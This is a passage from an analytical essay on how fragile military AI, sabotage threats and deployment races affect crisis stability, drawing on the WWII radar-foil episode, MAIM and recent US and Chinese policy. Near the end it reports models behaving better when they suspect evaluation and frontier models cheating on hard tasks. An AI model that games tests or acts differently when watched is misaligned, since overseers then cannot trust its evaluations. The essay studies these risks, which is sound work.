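The last effect is pressure to use an attack before it stops working. An attack that depends on the exact state of a model may fail after the next update. Suppose A updates its model every month and each update has a 30 per cent chance of closing the flaw that B has found. B's attack then has a 49 per cent chance of still working after two months and about a 12 per cent chance after six. If B thinks war is coming anyway, it may prefer to attack this month. A can come under similar pressure. If its engineers discover a flaw they can't repair, its leaders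 may consider striking before B can exploit it.

The time it takes to prepare a cyberattack can also be calming. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, whom Hoffman cites, point out that a state can't produce one at short notice, so it can't easily retaliate with one in anger. This helps only if the state hasn't already prepared its attack.

In 2023 Hoffman and Kim wrote a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on AI that advises political and military leaders. They describe three routes to escalation. A state's attack on a rival's AI may have unplanned effects. An unreliable system may give leaders false information. And leaders may discover that someone has compromised their system and then escalate deliberately, because, in the words of CSET's *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”*, the discovery calls into question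 "the survivability of critical capabilities". The brief limits this last route to cases where conflict appears imminent. In a quiet year A could switch the system off while its engineers looked for the damage, but in a crisis A would lose its warning just when it might need it.

Technical progress wouldn't completely remove the danger, because states have two motives for early intrusion and progress would weaken only one. If machine learning security matures as cryptography did, Hoffman argues, defenders will no longer need to know the enemy's methods in advance, but attackers who can't count on finding a flaw later will have even more reason to sabotage systems during development. If the field makes no progress, attackers can find flaws whenever they need them and don't have to break in early, but defenders will become more desperate for advance knowledge.

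### Dependence as a reason to strike first

In a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider described a related problem for digital technology as a whole, which she calls the capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital networks make armed forces far more effective in battle, but the forces then depend on networks that an enemy can attack. The National Interest's *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox* describes how this dependence gives both sides a reason to strike first. The enemy can do great damage by disabling the networks, and the dependent state could lose them if it waits.

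The danger requires both heavy dependence and an exploitable weakness, as Schneider makes clear in a later article. If A used its new warning system only to check its old radar crews, B would gain little by blinding it, even if the system had terrible flaws. The danger grows if A retires the old equipment and the crews find other jobs. How long A keeps its backups may therefore matter as much as when it deploys the new system.

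Scholars disagree about how real the danger is. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider and two colleagues, most work on nuclear command systems holds that vulnerabilities in them increase the incentive to strike first. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) contrasts this theoretical work with studies of actual cyber operations, war games and survey experiments, which find little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. Some of these studies even suggest that cyber operations give states a milder way to respond.

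She attributes the disagreement to the shape of the networks. A network of many small parts with many connections survives the loss of several parts. A network that sends everything through a few large hubs is cheaper and faster to run, but it can collapse if one hub fails. Hubs are especially dangerous because an attacker who is confident of doing wide and lasting damage has a stronger reason to escalate deliberately. In a complicated network that mixes nuclear and conventional forces, the attacker is less certain of the result, which makes deliberate escalation less tempting but accidents and misunderstandings more likely.

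Modern warning networks combine both designs. Their sensors are so numerous and varied that an attack on one does little harm, but they send their data to a few processing centres, where machine learning picks out signs of an attack. A's warning system is such a centre. Schneider considers attacks that exploit a government's trust in its data the most dangerous. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, she warns that the risk of data manipulation increases as surveillance networks become more entangled with AI.

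She derives these claims from network theory and doesn't test them against cases. But if she is right that certainty tempts attackers, fragile AI may protect its owner a little. A deception that worked on B's imitation of A's model may fail on the real one, and B can't test it there first. The most dangerous moment would then come just after B steals a current copy, when B is confident that the attack will work and knows that this confidence won't last.

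### A threat that disappears when spoken

If B has found a way to blind A's command system, it usually cannot win concessions by telling A about it, as Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. If B describes the method in enough detail to convince A, A can repair the weakness, but A will take a vaguer threat for a bluff. They call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that such capabilities are good for winning wars but bad for preventing them.

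Soviet leaders could parade nuclear missiles through Red Square because foreign governments could do almost nothing to stop a missile even if they knew all about it. Both superpowers therefore had a fairly good idea of how much damage a war would do. Attacks that rely on secret software flaws, by contrast, can stop working once the flaws are discovered. The computer program Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to prepare, but engineers patched the weaknesses it used within weeks of its discovery.

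A and B are in danger when one of these two kinds of weapon is used against the other. Suppose B has secretly disabled the network that A would use to order retaliation. In a crisis, A trusts its deterrent and B knows that the deterrent won't work, so neither expects to have to fight and neither backs down. In Chadefaux's model, war came from doubt about what the enemy knew, whereas here the danger comes from A's lack of doubt.

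Gartzke and Lindsay also consider the other possibilities. One in the table is a false alarm, in which A's detection system reports an intrusion that never happened.

| | B has not compromised A's system | B has compromised A's system |
|---|---|---|
| **A detects nothing** | Deterrence works normally. | War is more likely, because only B knows how weak A is. |
| **A detects a compromise but can't repair it** | B can bluff A into concessions, or A may strike while it still can. | B can force concessions for a short time, or A may strike while it still can. |
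| **A detects a compromise and repairs it** | A regains confidence but distrusts B more, and hostility may spiral. | The same. |

In the middle row, Gartzke and Lindsay disagree with Hoffman and Kim, who stress in their brief that leaders may escalate if they discover their systems have been compromised. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this is possible but think the discovery could equally persuade leaders that they are weaker than they believed and should make concessions. The response probably depends largely on whether the leaders think war is avoidable. Neither work offers cases that would settle the question, and the governments that might have such cases keep them secret.

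The best historical example in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* is a secret American programme called CANOPY WING, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. The documents describe plans to jam Soviet communications just before an attack and to send Soviet submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices. They suggest that a state would want such a capability, but don't show that the plans would have worked. The paper describes the added risk of nuclear war as tiny, but considers it greatest between unequal states, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger side is most able to break into the other's systems and the weaker side is least able to notice.

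AI could weaken the commitment problem. Engineers often can't repair a trained model quickly, so B might reveal a flaw in A's warning system and keep part of its advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that attacks that are hard to undo could support threats for a while. But A could turn the AI off and go back to its old radar, so B would have leverage only if A no longer had a fallback.

### Deploying before the rival finds the flaw

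Secret flaws give A a different reason for early deployment, one that doesn't depend on whether B's leaders understand that AI is fragile. Suppose A's system is worth 6 to A as long as B doesn't know its flaw, but −4 once B has found it, since B can then use the system to mislead A. (These numbers are invented and separate from those in the deployment game.) If q is the chance that B has found the flaw, the system is worth

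6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q.

The system is worth 4 if there is a 20 per cent chance that B has found the flaw, and 0 if the chance is 60 per cent. If A expects B's spies to raise the chance from 20 to 60 per cent over the coming year, A would lose the whole value of the system by waiting a year. A might then hurry even if B had no such system and no plan to build one.

But A's engineers could use the year to repair the flaw. Suppose a repaired system is worth 6 and an unrepaired one will be worth 0 by then. If the chance of a repair is r, waiting is worth 6r, which is more than the 4 A gets by acting now only if r is above two thirds. Repairs to trained models fail so often that few engineers could promise a chance that high.

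A would be more willing to wait if it could learn whether B knows about the flaw. Suppose the chance of a repair is one half. Without knowing this, A values waiting at 3 and deploying at once at 4, so it deploys. Now suppose A could find out at the end of the year whether B had discovered the flaw. If the repair failed, A would deploy in the 40 per cent of cases where B still didn't know and scrap the system in the others, which is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 4.2, so A would wait. But the obvious way to find out is to break into B's networks, which could frighten B for the reasons Hoffman gives.

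The calculation also leaves out that deployment may expose the flaw. B can learn little about a system in a laboratory, but once it is in service, B can fly aircraft towards A's border, release balloons or fire test missiles at odd angles, and infer how the model behaves from what A's forces do. If deployment immediately raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 per cent, the system would be worth only 1. Waiting with an even chance of a repair is worth 3, so A would wait.

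With these numbers, early deployment makes sense only if it leaves the chance of discovery below 30 per cent. A might manage this with a weapon that it stores for a single surprise attack. It would be harder with a warning system, which has to run every day. A could hide the system's alarms from B by keeping its forces still whenever one sounded, but then the system would be of little use.

### Foil strips over Hamburg

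In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each discovered the same flaw in radar without knowing whether the other had found it. Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. A strip of metal foil about half as long as the radio wave reflects it strongly, so a cloud of falling strips can look like a fleet of aircraft. The British scientist R. V. Jones suggested in 1937 that falling metal could create false echoes, and British trials confirmed it in early 1942. The British called the strips Window. German engineers discovered the effect independently at about the same time and called their strips Düppel, after the estate near Berlin where they tested them.

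Both air forces held back the foil strips for more than a year. British planners didn't know how much the Germans understood about the method, and they feared that the first bundle dropped over Germany would teach the Luftwaffe how to blind British radar. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned that the Germans would copy the method and could bomb British cities again. Fighter Command also opposed using the strips because they confused the radar in its own night fighters. Hermann Göring reportedly restricted all further German work in response to the test results, so that nothing would leak to the British.

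By the summer of 1943 Britain had less to fear from German use of foil, because Germany had far fewer bombers to send west and Britain had new radars that it expected to cope better. On the night of 24 July the Royal Air Force dropped its foil strips, called Window, on the way to Hamburg. German searchlights wandered, guns fired at random and night fighters couldn't find the bombers. The RAF lost 12 of 791 aircraft, about 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent on earlier raids on the city. The raids of the following days killed more than 30,000 people. In October German bombers dropped their own foil, Düppel, over England, and within months German night fighters had a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the original strips hardly affected.

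Doubt about what the rival knew led both Britain and Germany to hold back foil, whereas in the argument for early deployment it makes both sides hurry, because a rival's ignorance has opposite effects in the two cases. If Germany hadn't thought of foil, it was no threat to British radar as long as Britain kept the idea secret. But a rival that hasn't noticed the fragility of its own warning system will deploy that system, which is dangerous even if A says nothing.

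Britain had to weigh the benefit of using Window against the damage if Germany used foil in return. Suppose the benefit was 3 and the damage 8. If r is the chance that Germany would not otherwise have used foil, using Window would add an expected damage of 8r, so Britain should have used it only if r was below 37.5 per cent. It makes no difference whether Germany would have held back out of ignorance or out of fear of teaching Britain, because using Window at Hamburg removed both reasons. Once the damage Britain expected from German foil fell from 8 to 2, Britain would gain from using Window whatever the value of r. That roughly fits the timing of the decision, although the British also had other considerations, and one case can't show how states usually behave.

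Attacks on AI could produce the same kind of restraint. Hoffman notes that, because deceptions often carry over from one model to another, a state can learn how to improve its own defences by watching an attack succeed against someone else's. If A found a decoy that fooled both B's warning system and its own, it would have Britain's reason to keep the decoy secret. This would restrain A from attacking B's system, but it wouldn't slow A's deployment of its own. While keeping foil secret, Britain and Germany both continued to use radar that they knew the other might be able to blind, because the alternative was to have no radar at all.

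### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Vulnerability might restrain states more effectively if neither side kept it secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this case for the race to build superintelligence, arguing that no great power would let a rival get far ahead because the rival might either dominate everyone or lose control of its AI. Other states would therefore sabotage the project. Since each government can foresee this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker could expect devastating retaliation.

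They consider sabotage easy. Spies could read an AI company's internal messages, insiders could tamper with a model's training data, and hackers could disrupt its data centre's cooling. As a last resort, a state could bomb the data centre. Its rival couldn't protect a centre above ground from modern missiles. By their estimate, an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They think states are already in this situation and only have to recognise it together.

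Hendrycks and colleagues, however, set several conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. They should place large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope for inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

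The cyber commitment problem complicates this plan. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one advantage of covert sabotage is that training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may blame a failure on bad luck. But a government that blames its own engineers hasn't received a warning, and it will probably start again. The plan could still work if everyone knew that states were willing and able to sabotage each other, while the methods stayed secret. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that a reputation for skill can deter to some extent. Missiles would deter more clearly, because a data centre can't escape one even if its owner knows about the weapon in advance, but a missile strike on a great power's territory could easily start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

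Other critics doubt that states could observe each other's AI projects well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government might miss a rival's breakthrough or attack a project that posed no threat. Under MAIM, states would have to act on an estimate of what a research project will achieve. Mutual assured destruction never required such fine judgement, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

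A further drawback for A and B is that the idea gives A another reason to put its warning system into service early. B could perhaps sabotage the system during development and treat the sabotage as one more incident in a long rivalry. Once the system was guarding A against nuclear attack, A would have good reason to read any interference as the first move of such an attack. B would know this, so its threat of sabotage would be much weaker after deployment.

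## What governments have said and done about unreliable AI

The United States and China are the closest real counterparts to A and B. Both are building military AI, and each watches the other's progress closely. The argument for early deployment would fit them if their decision makers recognised that their own systems were fragile, doubted that the other side did, and deployed anyway. Official documents and Chinese military journals provide partial evidence on this.

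### What American officials acknowledge

The US defence department has addressed the problem of unreliable AI in writing since at least November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. FAS reported at the time that the directive was meant to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The possible causes it listed included malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks.

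Warnings about machine learning in particular came a few years later, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) quotes two of them. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, called deep neural networks immature in many respects, including reliability, fragility and "attackability". In a 2019 study ordered by Congress, the RAND Corporation found the department's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

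The armed forces also know from experience that unreliable defence software can cause deaths. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that in 1991 a timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Such incidents led to decades of investment in testing, but the resulting methods are much better suited to conventional software, whose rules engineers can trace, than to neural networks.

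Documents from 2026 provide better evidence that decision makers believed advisers' warnings than the warnings themselves do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which fragile systems lack. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon programmers have also had to treat AI-written code as "unverified input" since September, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security.

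A president's signature on an order that his staff drafted is weak evidence of what he personally thinks. Still, any Chinese official who reads these documents can see that the American government knows AI systems are fragile in general. The documents contain no information about specific flaws, or about how much the officials in charge of a particular system trust it.

### Speed before assurance

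In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Department of War is a second name that the Trump administration gave the Defense Department in 2025.) He doesn't define alignment, but CNAS cites a department glossary in which the word refers to whether a model's behaviour represents human preferences or values. Hegseth evidently expects the systems to go wrong sometimes and wants them in service anyway.

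In the deployment game, this amounts to claiming that L, the loss from being left behind, is larger than k, the harm from fragility. Even if that is true, waiting could still be the better choice if the United States were confident enough that its rivals would wait too. Hegseth doesn't discuss what the United States should do if its rivals held back. The British army memorandum of 1903 on railways left out the same case.

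The strategy turns this preference into instructions:

- Vendors should make it possible to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must remove "blockers" in testing and certification, as well as in data sharing, contracting and hiring.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute.
- Leading projects must report every month on how fast they deploy.
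- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources.

Five months later, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies, in a single memorandum, to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and to set up an AI test range and submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. Congress had already required the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Neither the memorandum nor Congress's requirement prevents deployment before this work is finished.

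Trump also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on 3 September, and press coverage up to early December doesn't seem to mention a new version, so the one from January 2023 apparently still applies. It has 24 pages, up from 15 in the original, and includes a flowchart of the decisions officials must make before approving a weapon. But Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits. The department must now review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this is the directive's first fixed review schedule. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, or give officials a yearly opportunity to relax them.

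The directive may also leave out much of what matters here, because it covers weapons that select and engage targets, while A's warning system only advises an officer. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon would have to change to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike.

Some specialists who worry about reliability still support the emphasis on speed. CNAS calls the urgency appropriate, but expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what the armed forces can do with AI. Scharre (2026) also thinks the strategy is right to focus on speed, but says the processes for assuring AI will need to catch up, which would mean that AI is being deployed faster than it can be assured.

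### Whether the United States has deployed early

The best-known American case so far is Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. At that pace, human review of each target would have to be brief unless many officers worked in parallel.

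This was fast, but it counts as early deployment only if the system had not met the department's own standards. An outsider can't judge that without knowing which tests the department required for this use and what the results were. If the Barrier Removal Board waives a testing requirement, a system that would have failed that test can still meet the department's remaining standards. The department could therefore deploy increasingly fragile systems without breaking its own rules.

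Passing a test may also mean less than it used to, because some models behave better when they suspect that someone is evaluating them. CNAS reports that in certain tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspicion more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. Such a large change between successive versions is a problem for a department that wants each new model within 30 days, because test results for the old model may be a poor guide to the new one.

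A CNAS article from July 2026 says no major American AI developer disputes that misalignment is real and unsolved. It cites a finding by METR that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their successful attempts at METR's hardest tasks. Such cheating matters more in a model that ranks targets than in one that summarises reports.

The department plans to rely on autonomy far more. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. He argued that war is changing faster than the processes that support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, has until October 2027 to establish a path to the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's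 leaders set near-term deadlines for this work on 30 November.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the army's plan to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028. One joint task force will handle both operational testing and deployment. This could speed up repairs after soldiers complain, but the people under pressure to deploy a system will also help judge whether it is ready.

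### What Chinese military writers acknowledge

Analysts often read Chinese professional journals to learn what the Chinese armed forces think about AI. An early CSET survey argues that high-level plans are poor evidence of what is happening in practice, and that sceptics can dismiss official statements from Beijing as insincere. It adds that journal articles are written for other Chinese experts, so their authors have less reason to tailor what they say to foreigners.

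Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 such articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty of the 59 came from authors in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies and 16 from the defence industry. Many of the authors had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough. They feared it could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or fire on their own side, and some added that it might perform badly in combat. They also worried that the PLA's standards and testing practices were too weak.

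American advisers have raised much the same concerns. But Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence policy, and many of them may know little about secret programmes. Censorship could also have removed the bluntest criticism. The survey is good evidence that Chinese experts understand that AI systems in general are fragile, but it remains uncertain whether their leaders recognise this.

A second survey, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, covers 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 whose titles contain the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military". Some writers call military AI a "necessary" option for armies everywhere, despite its problems with safety and reliability. In almost all the articles, the writers urge China to act quickly. One exception is a 2022 article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warn that reforms based on a vague understanding of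 AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

The surveys' results differ partly because the researchers chose their material differently. Bresnick focused on articles that discussed obstacles, so doubts were bound to be prominent. The results are still compatible, since an author can believe AI is unreliable and want China to develop it faster.

In 2016, after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University gave a reason for China to move quickly on AI. He thought China could make up for late mechanisation by buying equipment and for late adoption of information technology by taking time, but that a war might come before it could catch up in AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote. In the game this is a very high L, so China would need strong assurance of American restraint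 before it could wait. But Hu also warned against being eager for quick success.

More recent sources show what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which cover AI for command, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. A request shows that an office wanted to buy something, but not that a supplier delivered it or a unit uses it. Yuan (2026) cites Chinese articles, some as recent as 2026, on how generative AI could strengthen the armed forces, and one from 2024 on how AI changes the balance between offence and defence, the first of Jervis's two variables.

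Other conditions may slow China's deployment of military AI whatever its leaders believe. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* mentions the country's dependence on foreign chips, doubts about whether the PLA has enough skilled staff, and centralised decision making that may limit its use of AI advice. These obstacles weaken the fourth premise of the argument, that a state which doesn't recognise that its AI is fragile will deploy it. They also make a delay hard to interpret, since outside observers can't easily tell whether the PLA is being cautious or lacks chips.

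None of these sources documents a Chinese system that entered service before meeting the PLA's own standards. But they contain no test results or deployment records, so they don't rule this out.

### What each side expects of the other

Some American officials have long expected China to accept worse systems than the United States would. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, predicted that Russia and China would probably test their AI less rigorously and might field unsafe systems. In his June memorandum Trump accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but he doesn't mention whether those competitors think their systems work.

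The commission's forecast of what China would do could be correct even if Chinese experts understand the problem well. Many authors in Bresnick's survey were unhappy with the PLA's testing because they knew that AI could fail. The PLA might lack good tests because they are hard to design, or because other priorities come first. An American planner who treats weak testing as a sign of ignorance may therefore misread China, although the immediate danger from a badly tested system is the same either way.

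The American belief closest to the argument for early deployment appears in a question that Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016. He asked how the United States should respond if it kept humans in charge while its competitors handed decisions to "Terminators", and the machines turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". Like A, Work imagined a rival whose systems were both poor and dangerous to ignore. But he didn't conclude that the United States should deploy bad systems too.

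The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that China could immediately put its technology companies to work for the armed forces, whereas the United States would first have to pass a law. Bresnick's list of the obstacles China faces suggests that this is too simple. But if American leaders share the article's view, they will see almost no chance that China will wait.

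Chinese writers are more inclined to worry that the United States is too far ahead. According to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, they see it as a benchmark, a model to copy and a source of anxiety. The earliest article in that survey, from 1988, called for urgency because the Americans were making progress with software that advises commanders. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, which Chinese strategists read as a plan to use AI to preserve American superiority. Neither that survey nor Bresnick's was designed to find out whether Chinese writers think the Americans recognise the fragility of AI systems.

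Chinese researchers follow American policy closely. Less than three weeks after Trump signed the June memorandum, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) summarised it, beginning with the instruction to accelerate the adoption of AI. A Chinese official who also read the January strategy would learn that the American defence secretary knows about imperfect alignment and has decided to move fast anyway.

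This is a problem for the argument's third premise. Hegseth has announced both that the United States recognises the fragility and that it will deploy, so China hardly needs to doubt the recognition in order to expect deployment. China can still doubt American restraint. An ordinary security dilemma can operate without either state doubting that the other recognises the fragility, although such doubt could make it worse. The United States has more room for doubt about what China recognises, because the views of Chinese experts are easier to discern than those of Chinese leaders.

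### An arms race in belief

In 2021 Scharre argued that military AI competition was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which reserves the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Spending normally grows 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent and may grow as much as 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion.

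That figure can't describe 2026, since it predates the department's adoption of large language models. Wallace's test is also a poor fit for software. Even if AI spending had grown from $5 billion to $50 billion in a single year, the whole budget would have risen by only about 6 per cent. Two states could therefore race to deploy AI without meeting Wallace's definition. The Cipher Brief claims that the budget did not follow the January strategy, whereas Hegseth points to money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the large spending law of 2025. Even if the Cipher Brief is right, officials with a tight budget could still skip tests to save money.

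Scharre's more important claim is that belief in a race can be dangerous even if false. Armed forces that want to deploy before their competitors may accept accident-prone systems. He therefore advised governments to invest in testing, be more open about how they test, and avoid talk of an "AI arms race", a phrase Hegseth uses in the January strategy.

Scharre also explains why the danger is easy to overlook. A department can be too slow overall and still too hasty at the stage that matters, though people often assume that slow bureaucracies don't rush. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, thinks the department has historically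 deployed too little AI. He may be right, but particular systems may still enter service too soon.

### Other reasons to deploy too soon

A state may deploy AI early because it fears a rival that doesn't realize the systems are fragile, but it may also have other reasons. Each explanation below would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
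| **Fear of the rival's deployment** | Officials privately doubt a system but field it because they expect the rival to field one. | They would field it even if they were sure the rival would wait. |
| **Desire for an advantage** | Officials deploy whatever they expect the rival to do. | They slow down when the rival does. |
| **Underrated fragility** | Officials trust the system, and its failures surprise them. | Their internal papers are full of doubts. |
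| **Wartime need** | Deployment speeds up when fighting begins, even against an enemy without comparable AI. | Officials are just as hasty in peacetime. |
| **Procurement incentives** | Programmes skip tests to meet budget deadlines, even when no rival has a similar system. | Shortcuts follow news about the rival and ignore the budget calendar. |
| **Company lobbying** | Companies press for fewer limits and officials give way. | Officials press for fewer limits and companies resist. |

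Ukraine is the clearest case of wartime need. Russia had more tanks and aircraft, so Ukraine turned to cheap drones, which by one estimate cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. An army in that position loses ground every week it waits, even if its opponent has no AI. The explanation also fits Operation Epic Fury, since Central Command wanted targets for a campaign already under way and China was not the opponent. It fits American planning for a future conflict with China less well. In that planning, Hegseth has applied wartime reasoning in peacetime by telling officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

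The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is a well-documented example of procurement incentives leading to incomplete testing. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than complete testing. The decision to cut tests did not depend on fear that a rival would build a similar aircraft. The January strategy creates similar incentives for AI, because project leaders must report their deployment speed every month. But Hegseth introduced those reports because he thinks the country is in a race, so fear of rivals and procurement incentives may be working together.

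Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the US defense department responded with unprecedented coercive measures. The lobbying explanation would predict the reverse, with companies pushing weapons on a hesitant department. Other suppliers may have been more willing. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department two days after Anthropic's chief executive published a statement on the dispute, and the department had already planned to use Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic's resistance therefore doesn't refute the lobbying explanation, but it shows that the pressure for fewer limits came at least partly from the government.

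The possibility that officials underrate AI's fragility is harder to rule out. Hegseth writes that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", which suggests that he expects the problem to shrink. Armed forces are also used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents outside combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Officials who regard such losses as normal may set k too low even if they accept that AI fails. Such accidents are a poor guide to the risk from a flawed warning system, whose false alarm could start a war.

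Hegseth's and Trump's statements fit a desire for advantage at least as well as they fit fear. Hegseth wants "Military AI Dominance", and Trump promises a decisive and lasting lead over all adversaries. Neither offers to slow down if China does. In the game, a state that would deploy regardless of what it expects its rival to do has a k below 2, and knowing more about the rival would not change its decision. But a defence secretary trying to hurry a reluctant bureaucracy has little reason to mention what would make him wait.

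There is some evidence of the private doubts that the argument for early deployment depends on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Most thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Their answers concern the pursuit of AI leadership in general, so they don't show that anyone fielded a particular system against their own judgement because they expected China to field one.

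The public record can't show whether that has happened. Both the January strategy and the June memorandum provide for classified annexes, and nothing in the strategy requires the Barrier Removal Board to publish its waivers. Outsiders have no official account of how the PLA tests its AI. To confirm the argument, a historian would need to find that a test report persuaded officials their system was not ready, and that they then decided to deploy it because they expected the rival to go ahead. The case would match the argument in full if the officials also believed the rival hadn't noticed that its own system was fragile.

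## Making a shared weakness common knowledge

If the leaders of A and B each privately distrust their own warning systems, they could try telling each other. This would be a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a state less likely to misread what its rival is doing. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Cold War blocs agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, so that neither would mistake an exercise for an invasion. Foreign observers could check those announcements against what the troops did, but they would find it much harder to check whether a leader really distrusts a warning system.

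### What each measure would tell a rival

A and B can share what they know in at least five ways. Each affects different beliefs and gives the rival different reasons for doubt.

| Measure | Whose beliefs change | Whether the rival can believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint statement** | Each leader hears the other acknowledge the fragility and knows that the other heard it too, so every level of belief can change at once. | Only partly. Words cost little, and a leader may sign for other reasons. |
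| **Published test failures** | If A publishes, B learns that A's engineers know, and A can expect B to have read the results. A learns nothing about B. | B can believe the failures, since they embarrass A. B can't tell whether A's leaders accept them. |
| **Shared testing methods** | Each side may find flaws in its own system that it had missed, and learns what the other side's engineers look for. | Each side can try the method on its own machines, but doesn't see the other's results. |
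| **Incident channel** | When A reports a failure, B learns that A's officials know about it. | Usually, in quiet times. In a crisis, an attacker would also call its attack an accident. |
| **Observed exercises** | Both sides watch the same event and see each other watching. | Observers can trust their own eyes, but the host chooses the conditions and could stage a success or even a failure. |

The measures work better together. If A's engineers publish test failures and A's defence minister then cites them in a joint statement, B learns that the minister knows about the failures, and B's engineers can check the published results.

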